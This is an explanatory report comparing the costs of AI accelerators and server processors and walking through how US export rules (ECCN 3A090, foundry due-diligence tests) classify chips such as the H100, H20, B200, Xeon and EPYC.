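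The EPYC's price doesn't include memory, so it only appears to match the H100 on price per unit of bandwidth. Adding one terabyte at $15 per gigabyte would double the EPYC's figure to about $18 for each gigabyte per second. The EPYC also needs a faster type of memory module, called MRDIMM, to reach its full 1,638 gigabytes per second. With ordinary modules it reaches 1,024.

Accelerators have improved by about 49% a year on this measure. Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each, and finds that accelerators provided 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. By the same calculation at 8 bits, the Xeon provides 3.0 × 10¹¹ and the EPYC 0.9 × 10¹¹. The average accelerator bought a year ago was therefore about 5 times as cost-effective as the Xeon is now, and 16 times as cost-effective as the EPYC.

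### Useful life and the cost of ownership

The hourly cost of owning a chip is

**(chip + rest of server) / hours of useful life + power × electricity price**

Useful life is hard to estimate. Epoch AI studied how long developers kept using leading accelerators for the largest models. The median time from a chip's release to the publication of the last such model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. But chips keep working after that. Cloud companies still rent out Nvidia's V100, which is from before 2020, and Meta has extended the planned life of some older data centers because it can't get new servers fast enough.

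The calculations here use four years, or 35,040 hours. They also assume $20,000 per chip for the rest of the server and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity, including cooling. For an accelerator, the $20,000 pays for its share of the host processors, network equipment and casing. For a server processor, most of it would go on memory. Each server draws 1.8 watts for every watt its main chips draw, the same ratio as in Nvidia's DGX B200. For the B200, this gives

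($35,000 + $20,000) / 35,040 + 1.8 × $0.10 = $1.75 per hour

The same formula gives $1.58 per hour for the H100, $1.06 for the Xeon and $1.10 for the EPYC. Electricity is about a tenth of each total, so useful life affects the result far more than electricity does. The B200 would cost $2.27 per hour if it lasted three years and $1.23 if it lasted six.

### Hourly rental

Renting an accelerator costs considerably more. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives median on-demand prices for November 2026 of $3.92 per hour for an H100, $7.99 for a B200 and $9.32 for a B300. On-demand customers can stop renting at any time. A B200 rented out around the clock at $7.99 per hour would earn back its $55,000 in under ten months.

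The difference between the $7.99 rental price and the $1.75 ownership cost isn't all profit, because the ownership figure excludes the building, the network between servers, staff, interest and the hours when nobody rents the chip. Scarcity probably also explains much of the gap, since CNAS reported in May that renting an H100 cost more than it had several years earlier.

Rental prices also vary widely. Sarı found the H200, an H100 with more memory, listed at $2.09 to $13.78 per hour. Customers who commit in advance pay less, with a median of $5.02 per hour for the B300. Customers who let the provider interrupt their work typically save about 46% on recent chips. A quoted rental price is therefore hard to interpret without its terms.

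Cloud companies rent out server processors in small parts, so there is no comparable price per chip. If 128 customers share an EPYC 9996, as in the earlier example, the owner's cost is less than one cent per customer per hour.

### The cost of an AI job

The example here is a job of 10²¹ 16-bit operations, enough for a model with 70 billion weights to process about 7 billion tokens of text. Each chip is assumed to run at half its peak speed.

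| Chip | Cost per hour | Hours needed | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | $1.75 | 247 | $430 |
| H100 | $1.58 | 562 | $890 |
| Xeon 6980P, AMX | $1.06 | 2,120 | $2,250 |
| EPYC 9996 | $1.10 | 6,610 | $7,300 |
| Xeon 6980P, AVX-512 only | $1.06 | 16,800 | $17,800 |

The B200 is the most expensive chip in the table and the cheapest way to do the job. But for someone who has to rent it at $7.99 per hour, the job costs $1,970, only slightly less than on a Xeon they own. A company with idle Xeons might reasonably use them for a job of this size if it can wait. (A full training run on server processors raises other problems, which a later section covers.)

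### The cost of a web job

Suppose the shoe shop has to serve a billion pages, and each takes a thousandth of a second on one EPYC core. With its 256 cores busy half the time, the EPYC serves 128,000 pages per second and finishes in 2.2 hours, at a cost of $2.40.

The Xeon is slower at this kind of work. On SPECrate, a standard test of how many ordinary programs a server can run at once, two Xeon 6980Ps have a published score of 2,510, while AMD estimates 4,900 for two EPYC 9996s. If page serving follows the same ratio, the Xeon needs 4.2 hours and the job costs $4.50. The EPYC's lead may be somewhat smaller, because its score is AMD's own estimate.

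A B200 can't run the shop's existing software. If the owner put the software on a DGX B200, the server's two Xeon processors would do the work while the eight accelerators sat idle. The server would cost about $13.30 per hour even with the accelerators drawing only idle power. If its processors were as fast as two 6980Ps, the billion pages would cost $28, about 12 times as much as on the EPYC. Rewriting the software for the accelerators wouldn't help much, because they handle its many branches badly.

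### CSET's 2020 cost claim

In 2020, CSET wrote that running an AI application on older AI chips or general-purpose chips could cost "tens to thousands of times more" than on leading-edge AI chips. According to a companion CSET brief, specialized design made chips 10 to 1,000 times more cost-effective for training, and newer transistors contributed at least another factor of 10 over a chip's three-year life.

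We can test the design claim by dividing the cost of a job on each current server processor by its cost on a B200. The conversation figures use the speed limits calculated earlier for a model with 70 billion weights.

| Job | Xeon 6980P, AMX | EPYC 9996 | Xeon 6980P, AVX-512 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 5 times | 17 times | 41 times |
| Arithmetic at 4 bits on the B200, 8 bits on the processors | 10 times | 34 times | 83 times |
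| Conversations with 167 users at once | 6 times | 4 times | 10 times |
| A conversation with one user | 6 times | 3 times | 6 times |

So the difference is still tens of times for heavy arithmetic on processors that lack matrix units or don't use them. None of these comparisons shows a difference close to a thousandfold. For conversations, the difference is usually less than tenfold because memory bandwidth limits the B200 too, although people using the EPYC would wait longer for answers.

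These ratios assume that every chip reaches the same fraction of its peak. If the Xeon reached only an eighth of its peak with AMX, as in OmoriYu's test of an earlier model, while the B200 reached half, the ratio of 5 in the table would rise to 21. The ratios also depend on Nvidia's pricing. If Nvidia sold the B200 for $12,800, twice the estimated production cost, 16-bit arithmetic would cost 8 times as much on the Xeon with AMX as on the B200, and 26 times as much on the EPYC.

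CSET's claim about older chips holds up only over long periods. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 from 2016. But the A100, from 2020, rents for $1.94 per hour, so 16-bit arithmetic on it costs only 1.8 times as much as on a rented B200. CSET expected the electricity costs of older chips to grow to "unaffordable levels". The B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100, according to Epoch AI, so the job of 10²¹ operations would use about $130 of electricity on A100s, compared with $44 on B200s. The difference is small compared with the price of a new accelerator, and owners have good reason to keep old accelerators running while they are scarce.

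## How to decide whether a chip is controlled as an AI accelerator under US export rules

US export rules classify chips mainly by a formula based on arithmetic speed. Under this formula, the H100, H200 and B200 need export licenses for China, but the EPYC 9996 does not. Applied literally, the formula also restricts the Xeon 6980P, a general-purpose server processor, because its matrix units are fast enough. A seller therefore has to do the calculation rather than rely on the product's name.

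The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, lists restricted goods under export control classification numbers (ECCNs). ECCN 3A090 covers advanced accelerators in paragraphs a and b, and HBM in paragraph c. The thresholds below come from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 did not change the technical thresholds.

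### Step 1: calculate total processing performance

Total processing performance (TPP) combines speed and number precision:

**TPP = 2 × multiply-adds per second (in trillions) × bit length**

The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication. If a datasheet already counts operations, TPP is the peak throughput, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length. The H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits the result is almost the same, 989 × 16 = 15,824, because the chip does about half as many operations on numbers twice as long.

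The definition avoids most of the datasheet errors described earlier. Sellers must calculate TPP from dense figures, not sparse ones, and use the highest value if it varies with precision. The B300's TPP is therefore about 60,000, its value with 4-bit numbers, rather than the 1,232 it gets with 8-bit whole numbers.

A seller adds up the TPP of every processing unit on the chip, using the theoretical maximum speed, which BIS assumes to be the highest figure the maker advertises. This works well for a GPU with a datasheet but is awkward for a server processor, because the maker usually publishes several clock speeds and no total for matrix arithmetic.

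The November 2026 rule on remote access provides a check on the H100's result. It sets a limit of 12 million TPP, which TechCrunch estimates equals about 750 H100s, or 16,000 TPP each, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### Step 2: calculate performance density

**performance density = TPP / applicable die area in square millimeters**

The applicable area is the total area of all logic dies with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it. Factories adopted these transistors about two generations before the 7-nanometer node, so every computing die compared here counts. Memory dies are excluded from the area. The H100's performance density is 15,832 / 814 = 19.4.

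Disabled circuits still count toward the die area but add nothing to TPP, so a maker can lower both TPP and performance density by switching off part of a large die.

### Step 3: compare both numbers with the thresholds

Paragraph a covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a lower TPP if their performance density is high enough. Paragraph b covers a range of chips below those thresholds.

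| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | Neither | Neither | b | a |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | Neither | b | b | a |
| 4,800 or more | a | a | a | a |

Both upper limits lie just below Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, which has a TPP of 4,992 and a density of about 6.0.

### Step 4: check whether the chip is for data centers

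A chip below 4,800 TPP is exempt from both paragraphs if the maker has not "designed or marketed" it for data centers. This exemption mainly covers gaming GPUs. A chip at 4,800 TPP or more falls under paragraph a regardless of its market, but the seller may be able to use a license exception if the chip isn't for data centers.

The exceptions, NAC and ACA, are available for paragraph a chips that are not for data centers and paragraph b chips that are for data centers. Before shipping to China, the seller must notify BIS, which can then require a license application.

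### Step 5: find the license policy

The license requirement depends on where the chip is going and who is buying it. BIS sorts countries into groups, and D:5, which includes China, is the group under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that the November rule restored the license requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. These groups cover about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule also extended the requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with US headquarters are exempt in those five countries if the seller files monthly reports, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

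Whether a chip needs a license also depends on where the customer is headquartered. Since November 2023, a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau has needed a license for these chips even at its sites elsewhere, such as a German data center owned by a Chinese company (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered*, 2026). A later section covers the separate restrictions on data centers that rent computing to such companies.

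BIS normally applies a presumption of denial to license applications for exports to China, meaning it refuses unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve. In January 2026 it switched to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The seller also has to meet several conditions, described below.

### The results

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Paragraph | Sale to a customer in China |
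|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | a | Case-by-case review |
| H200 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | a | Case-by-case review |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Neither | License needed since April 2025 |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 1,600 | 22.5 | a | Presumption of denial |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | a | Exception, with notice to BIS |
| RTX 5080 (gaming) | 3,602 | 378 | 9.5 | Neither (not for data centers) | No license under 3A090 |
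| EPYC 9996 | 1,337 | about 1,320 | 1.0 | Neither | No license under 3A090 |
| Xeon 6980P with AMX | 4,194 | about 1,800 | 2.3 | b | Exception, with notice to BIS |

The table uses Nvidia's peak speeds, halved for the two gaming GPUs because their advertised speeds assume sparsity. Figures for the server processors use base clocks and exclude the input/output dies. A chip listed as "No license under 3A090" may still need a license, because other rules restrict sales to particular companies and to military users.

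The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so the two have the same TPP. The RTX 5080 would be in paragraph a if there were no data-center test. Nvidia's L4 has a TPP of only 1,940 but is in paragraph a because its density is 6.6 and Nvidia sells it for data centers.

The EPYC would fall outside both paragraphs even at its top clock speed of 4.1 gigahertz, where its TPP would be 2,149 and its density 1.6. Counting its input and output dies would only lower the density.

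### The Xeon's uncertain result

The Xeon's classification depends on its clock speed. Each core does 1,024 operations per clock with 16-bit numbers, so at 2 gigahertz the 128 cores have a TPP of 4,194, which puts the chip in paragraph b. Above 2.29 gigahertz, TPP passes 4,800 and the chip moves to paragraph a. Intel advertises a top speed of 3.9 gigahertz, which would give a TPP of 8,179. The chip couldn't run all its matrix units that fast, but the rule uses the theoretical maximum, and it isn't obvious which clock speed that means for a server processor.

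The total also depends on which circuits one counts. Each core has AVX-512 vector circuits as well as a matrix unit. If the vector circuits count as separate processing units, they add 524 at 2 gigahertz and bring the total to 4,719, less than 2% below the paragraph a threshold. The density is less sensitive, because the input and output dies would have to add more than 820 square millimeters to bring it below 1.6 and take the chip out of paragraph b.

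Intel can't use the data-center test to exclude a server processor, which is for data centers by definition. 3A090 also doesn't exempt CPUs by name, and it covers any integrated circuit with a digital processing unit. A note in the entry lists GPUs, TPUs, "co-processors/accelerators" and other types that the entry includes. The note doesn't mention CPUs, and Intel could argue that BIS therefore didn't mean to cover them, but the note doesn't exclude the types it leaves out.

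An exporter should start from Intel's own classification rather than this calculation, because Intel knows the real matrix-unit clocks and die areas. Intel publishes an ECCN for each processor in the trade-compliance details on its product pages. If the calculation points to a different ECCN, the exporter should ask Intel for the TPP behind its classification. James reports that Intel and AMD signed long-term deals with Chinese customers in 2026, which suggests that Intel has a lawful way to ship Xeons to China. But those deals may be for smaller models, or Intel may be using the exception for paragraph b.

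Smaller Xeons are much easier to classify. A model with 73 cores or fewer running at 2 gigahertz has a TPP below 2,400, and it would fall outside both paragraphs if its density matched the 6980P's. Two processors with identical cores can therefore be classified differently just because one has more of them.

### October 2022: speed and links

BIS created 3A090 for chips in October 2022, along with 4A090 for computers and other products that contain them, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*. The original 3A090 covered a chip only if its speed reached the equivalent of 4,800 TPP and its links to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second. This test was based on the idea that training large models requires both.

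Nvidia responded by slowing the links between chips. The A800 was an A100 with links that ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, and the H800 was an H100 with 400 instead of 900. Nvidia could then sell both in China without a license, even though they kept their full speed for AI arithmetic.

The H800's slower links slow training only a little. In the earlier example of eight H100s training a small model, they would lengthen the gradient exchange from 0.023 to 0.053 seconds and the whole step by about 9%. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

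### October 2023: density

A year later BIS removed the link condition and kept the speed threshold, which put the A800 and H800 under control. It also added a performance density criterion to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into the equivalent of a restricted one, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023).

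Because silicon is expensive, the density limits raise the cost of replacing one powerful chip with several weaker ones. Suppose a buyer wants the arithmetic speed of one H100 from several data-center chips, each with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800. To stay outside both paragraphs, each chip must have a density below 1.6, so together they would need at least 9,900 square millimeters of silicon, the area of 12 H100 dies. Chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 can have a density of up to 3.2, which reduces the total to the area of six dies.

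Chips below 1,600 TPP face no limit on performance density. Ten chips at 1,599 TPP each would slightly exceed an H100 in total, and at the H100's density they would need about the same amount of silicon. The buyer would still have to package ten chips, give each its own memory, and connect them. That is a serious handicap for training a large model but hardly matters for running many copies of a small one.

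Paragraph b dates from the same revision. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls it a "gray zone" of chips that need advance notice and could face further restrictions. The notice requirement let BIS see which chips were going to China before deciding whether to block them.

### April 2025: the H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just below the new thresholds. It uses the same die as the H100, with most of the arithmetic speed disabled. Its TPP is 2,368. At 2,400, a density of 1.6 would be enough to put it in paragraph b. Below 2,400, the density threshold is 3.2, and the H20's density is 2.9.

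The H20 still has more memory than the H100, with 96 gigabytes of HBM, and more memory bandwidth, at 4,000 gigabytes per second. When it runs the 70-billion-weight model from earlier sections for a single user, it can generate at most 57 tokens per second, compared with 48 for the H100.

The H20's lead is larger when it serves many users. It has room for 39 conversations of 4,000 tokens each and could produce about 1,630 tokens per second in total, compared with 15 conversations and 630 tokens per second on a single H100. In training or processing long prompts, where arithmetic limits speed, the H20 runs at 15% of the H100's speed. The 2023 thresholds therefore restricted training performance as BIS intended but had little effect on text generation.

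In April 2025 the US government notified Nvidia directly that it would need a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip with the same memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or combination of the two. The government left the published thresholds in 3A090 unchanged, so someone who classifies the H20 from the text alone will get the wrong answer. Asking the maker whether it has received such a notice can reveal the extra requirement. The government reversed course that summer and agreed to license H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue.

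### January 2026: the H200

Each earlier change had closed a gap, but in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its policy. *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (BIS, 2026) presents the change as following President Trump's announcement on December 8, 2025 that the United States would allow H200 sales. The rule's stated aim, in the Federal Register (2026), is to secure the national security benefits of US leadership in AI. On this view, the earlier policy had failed commercially because a near-ban on sales had kept US companies out of the Chinese market.

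The limits seem to have been set with existing products in mind. The rule names two chips, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, just inside the limits of 21,000 and 6,500. The H200, at 15,832 and 4,800, is well inside both limits, while the B200 exceeds both.

This was also the first time BIS put a memory limit into its published policy for these chips, which addresses the weakness the H20 had exposed. But the limit affects only how BIS reviews an application. Memory still plays no part in deciding whether a chip falls under paragraph a or b.

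To get a case-by-case review, the seller has to certify that:

- the chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared
- exports will not delay US orders or take factory capacity from chips for US customers
- shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received
- the buyer will screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely
- an independent US laboratory will test samples from each shipment before export

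The cap limits China's share of each product, but the absolute number can be large. If US customers had received a million H200s, for example, up to 500,000 could go to China, which together would match the arithmetic speed of 500,000 H100s.

The requirement that the chip was already on sale prevents Nvidia from designing a new chip to fit under the limits, as it did with the H800 and H20. A chip with one of the B200's two dies and half its memory would have a TPP of 18,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second, below both limits, but it wouldn't qualify if Nvidia introduced it now.

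Oddly, the policy is stricter on exports to Chinese companies' data centers abroad than on exports to China. An application to send H200s from the United States to a company in Shanghai gets a case-by-case review, but one to send the same chips to that company's data center in Germany still faces a presumption of denial.

### A processor and a GPU in one package

AMD's MI300A combines 24 server-processor cores, a GPU and HBM in one package. It doesn't need to be classified as either a processor or an accelerator, because TPP is a sum over all the processing units in the package. The GPU alone gives it a TPP of about 15,700, which puts it under paragraph a, and the processor cores add a percent or two at most.

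Combining the two matters more for weaker chips, because the processor dies add to the area and can lower the density. An accelerator die with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimeters has a density of 6.7, so it belongs in paragraph a if it is for data centers. If the maker packages it with 400 square millimeters of processor dies that have a TPP of 200, the package has a TPP of 2,200 and a density of 3.1, which puts it outside both paragraphs. The accelerator die is still as fast as before.

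This way out works only below a TPP of 4,800, because density no longer matters from that point up. Even a package with a TPP of 4,700 would need over 2,900 square millimeters of logic dies to get its density below 1.6. But the maker of a modest inference chip that needs a host processor anyway might have good commercial reasons to put both in one package.

When the processor and the accelerator are in separate packages, as in Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, each gets its own classification. A board or server that contains both falls under 4A090 because of the accelerator. The Xeons inside a DGX B200 therefore need a license when they ship as part of that server, even if they would not need one when shipped alone.

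Whether HBM is controlled also depends on its package. Paragraph c covers memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of its area. An HBM stack in the H100 provides 670 gigabytes per second, so if it covers about 110 square millimeters, its ratio is about 6. An ordinary memory chip that provides 6.4 gigabytes per second from 80 square millimeters has a ratio of 0.08, so the two are easy to tell apart. But paragraph c does not apply to HBM in the same package as a processor if the package's main function is processing. This is why each H20 shipped to China could contain 96 gigabytes of HBM without falling under any paragraph of 3A090.

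### Inference chips without HBM

An accelerator without HBM can still fall under paragraph a or b, since neither refers to memory. The L4 draws only 72 watts and uses ordinary graphics memory with a bandwidth of 300 gigabytes per second, but it is still in paragraph a. Intel's upcoming D-series GPU, which uses smartphone-type memory, performs up to 1,300 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 10,400, or 5,200 if Intel's figure includes sparsity, and both are above 4,800. Despite its modest speed and bandwidth, the D-series would also face a presumption of denial for China because it was not on sale in January 2026.

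Some inference chips use no DRAM. Groq's first chip stores weights in 230 megabytes of SRAM, the type of memory used for caches, with a bandwidth of about 80,000 gigabytes per second. It does 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 6,000 and it falls under paragraph a. But the January 2026 limit counts only DRAM bandwidth, which would be zero for this chip. Its small memory is a drawback, since a 70-gigabyte model would need more than 300 of these chips.

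The rule is less effective against a chip with slow arithmetic but fast memory. Matching the H100's 48 tokens per second for one user takes only 6.7 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a TPP of 54. With enough memory bandwidth, a chip could do this while staying far below a TPP of 1,600. Companies in China can't easily build such a chip while HBM is restricted, but a foreign maker could sell it to them with the HBM already in the package. BIS could stop those sales with a notice like the one for the H20, but only after learning of the chip.

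### Do the thresholds reach mainstream products?

Chip companies object that the thresholds restrict ordinary products. Nvidia argued that the worldwide licensing plan in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would control technology already common in gaming PCs. The November 2026 rule has repealed that plan. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, supports the objection, since it exceeded 4,800 TPP in 2022 and Nvidia made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

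The data-center test already exempts gaming GPUs with a total processing performance below 4,800, and license exceptions are available for faster ones. Restricting the fastest gaming GPUs also makes practical sense, because a chip's usefulness for AI doesn't depend on how Nvidia markets it. Workshops in China, for example, have refitted RTX 4090s with coolers for servers.

That answer gets weaker as chips improve, because the thresholds are fixed. Nvidia's RTX 4080, from 2022, has a TPP of about 3,120, and its successor, the RTX 5080, has 3,602. Two more gains of the same percentage, about 15% each, would bring this second-tier gaming GPU to 4,800. Defenders of a fixed threshold can reply that a given amount of computing is just as useful to a foreign military even if gamers also have it. That is a fair reason not to raise the limit automatically each year, but the number of ordinary products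 above it will keep growing.

The objection is strongest for server processors, which can't use the gaming exemption. Intel's next large Xeon will have up to 256 cores. If it used the current matrix units at 2 gigahertz, its TPP would be 8,389, which would put it in paragraph a. A company in Vietnam or Saudi Arabia might then need a license for a processor it wanted for ordinary work such as payroll.

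BIS could avoid this by raising the 4,800 threshold for chips with a low density. The Xeon's density is 2.3 at its base clock, and the next model's would be similar if its die area grows in proportion to its core count. Among the accelerators above, only the H20 has a density below 6. But chips like the H20 could then have a higher TPP without being controlled. Two 800-square-millimeter dies with a density just under 5.92 would together have a TPP of about 9,400, four times that of the H20, so BIS would still need an upper limit on TPP or a separate limit on memory bandwidth.

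## How chip factories check whether a customer's design is an AI accelerator

Export classification starts from a chip's speed, which its designer knows. TSMC and Samsung make chips for other companies and often can't confirm how fast those chips will be. US rules therefore rely on facts that a factory can check more easily: the process it used, the size of the dies, who designed them and who packages them. Since November 2026, the designer's home country has often determined the result, so a factory has to treat even a Chinese company's phone processor as a data-center accelerator.

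### What a factory can't confirm

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in January 2025 why a customer's layout isn't enough to tell a factory what it is making, even though the layout shows every circuit. A contract may forbid the factory to analyze the design file, and performance is hard to work out from the file anyway. A factory that makes only the die also has no control over what another company later puts in the package.

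Suppose a designer orders a die with a TPP of 3,000 and says it is for cars. That is below 4,800, the threshold at which a chip is controlled regardless of its market. A packaging company then joins two of the dies into a chip with a TPP of 6,000, but the factory has seen only the TPP of a single die.

### TSMC's dies in Huawei's accelerators

US rules have kept TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die that TSMC had made. According to press reports at the time, the die matched one produced for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied having any business with Huawei. In January 2025, BIS added Sophgo to its Entity List, which names companies that need a license to receive US technology.

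Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the compute governance paper discussed earlier, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies of this design. An Ascend 910B does roughly 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about a third of an H100's peak. If every die had ended up in a working accelerator, their combined peak would have matched that of more than 900,000 H100s. Some dies were surely defective, but even half that number would be a very large leak.

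### The 2023 red flag

BIS had already given factories a warning sign in October 2023. If a customer's chip would have more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, the factory had to assume that the chip probably needed a license, whatever speed the customer claimed. The factory then had to investigate the order and, if doubts remained, ask BIS for an opinion or apply for a license.

The combination separates large accelerators from server processors fairly well. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and HBM, while the EPYC 9996 has no HBM. But the flag misses smaller accelerators such as Nvidia's L4, which falls under paragraph a of ECCN 3A090 but has about 36 billion transistors and no HBM. BIS acknowledged that chips below 50 billion transistors could meet the 3A090 thresholds and that the flag gave factories no guidance on them. A customer could also order a die just under the limit and have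 it packaged into a larger chip elsewhere.

### The January 2025 test

The January 2025 rule reversed the default, so a factory or packaging company must now presume that any advanced logic chip it exports falls under 3A090.a and is for data centers, unless it can show otherwise. Presuming that the chip is for data centers removes the exemption for slower chips made for other markets, such as gaming GPUs. Note 1 to 3A090.a sets out the test, which in its original form works as follows.

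1. **Process.** Did the factory use a 16- or 14-nanometer process or a newer one, or transistors that stand up from the silicon surface? If not, the presumption doesn't apply. The factory can answer this from its own records.
2. **Designer.** Is the designer "approved" or "authorized"? If so, the presumption falls away, and the designer's own figures for TPP and performance density decide the classification.
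3. **Packager.** If the designer has neither status, who packages the chip? It must be either the factory itself, at a site outside Macau and country group D:5, or a packaging company that BIS has approved. Otherwise the presumption stands.
4. **Transistor count.** Can that packager attest that the finished package is below the limit in the table? If so, the presumption falls away. If not, the factory must follow every rule that applies to a 3A090.a chip.

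| Date of shipment | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2029 or later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

BIS's explanation of the rule gives no separate figure for 2028. The 2027 limit presumably continues, but a company planning shipments for 2028 should ask BIS.

The packager estimates the transistor count without anyone having to open the design file. It multiplies each die's area by the number of transistors per square millimeter that the process can achieve, then adds up the dies in the package. This method overstates the count. TSMC's 5-nanometer generation can fit roughly 138 million transistors per square millimeter, so the H100's 814 square millimeters count as 112 billion, although the chip has 80 billion.

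### Approved and authorized designers

The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon, Apple and Google's parent Alphabet, along with Boeing and the payments company Block. To join, a designer applies to BIS, and a committee of several US agencies reviews its ownership, customers and record on export rules. A company based in China or elsewhere in group D:5 can't join, because BIS thinks it could come under pressure to give factories false information.

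Authorized status was meant to let business continue while other designers applied. It is open to companies headquartered in Taiwan or in country groups A:1 and A:5 (mostly US allies), as long as they have no parent in Macau or group D:5. The designer gives information about itself and its chips to the factory, which reports to BIS every quarter. The factory also fills in a questionnaire about the customer, with questions such as whether the customer seems to be overpaying or has named a freight company as the final destination.

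BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the end date for the open-ended version of this status from April 13 to December 31, 2026. After that date, a designer counts as authorized only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days. BIS expected the extension to add about 20 approved designers.

The list of approved packaging companies has 24 names, including Amkor, ASE, Intel, Samsung and TSMC. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) points out that there is no matching list of approved factories. Any factory that does its own packaging outside the excluded countries could therefore attest to the count. BIS is relying on very few factories being able to make such chips.

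### Server processors and accelerators in the same test

The table shows what would happen to seven chips if their designers were neither approved nor authorized but an approved company packaged them. The transistor counts for Alibaba's and Groq's chips are the published totals, and the others are transistor density multiplied by area. The EPYC estimate uses the density of TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which is lower than that of the 2-nanometer process AMD uses. The Xeon estimate uses an assumed density of 100 million transistors per square millimeter, which is probably too low.

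| Chip | Transistors (billion) | HBM | 2023 red flag | 2025 count test | Paragraph by speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 9996 | at least 285 | No | No | Fails | Neither |
| Xeon 6980P | about 180 | No | No | Fails | b |
| Alibaba Yitian 710 (server processor) | 60 | No | No | Fails | Neither |
| H100 | 112 | Yes | Yes | Fails | a |
| Nvidia L4 | 41 | No | No | Fails | a |
| Groq's first accelerator | 27 | No | No | Passes | a |
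| Xiaomi XRING O1 (phone processor) | 24 | No | No | Passes | Neither |

Transistor count is a poor way to tell AI accelerators from server processors. The EPYC has more than twice as many transistors as the H100, because caches and branch prediction use transistors just as multipliers do. Each of the EPYC's eight computing dies has at least 36 billion, so even a small server processor with one such die would fail a transistor-count test in 2026 and 2027.

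Lacking HBM doesn't clear the server processors either, because it raises the transistor limit to at most 40 billion, which helps only chips in a narrow range. The 2023 flag depended on HBM, but the 2025 test depends mostly on who designed the chip. AMD can have the EPYC made without trouble because it is an approved designer, so its own figure for the chip's speed is accepted.

Since January 2025, TSMC has had to treat Alibaba's Yitian 710 as an AI accelerator, though it is an ordinary 128-core server processor for Alibaba's cloud, with no HBM and little capacity for matrix arithmetic. Alibaba can't get approved or authorized status because it is Chinese, and the chip's 60 billion transistors are twice the limit.

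The test can also pass a chip that is an AI accelerator. Groq's chip is fast enough for paragraph a, but it is made on a 14-nanometer process and has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Passing doesn't lift the export restrictions on such a chip. It only lets the factory rely on the customer's figures, which a dishonest customer would falsify. BIS wrote that a chip below the limit was "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip, which seems too confident given that Groq's was already on the market.

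### The November 2026 revision

A customer could also split a large design into smaller dies. At the H100's performance density, a die of 215 square millimeters would have a TPP of about 4,200 and count as just under 30 billion transistors. Four of these dies together would slightly exceed an H100's arithmetic speed. The customer could report each die's speed truthfully and lie only about its purpose, since a die this slow is exempt if it isn't for data centers.

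In *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, the Korean journalist 이 (2026) describes the revision as a response to schemes in which Chinese investors could set up a front company in Southeast Asia, keep each design below the transistor limit, and order the chips from factories in Korea or Taiwan.

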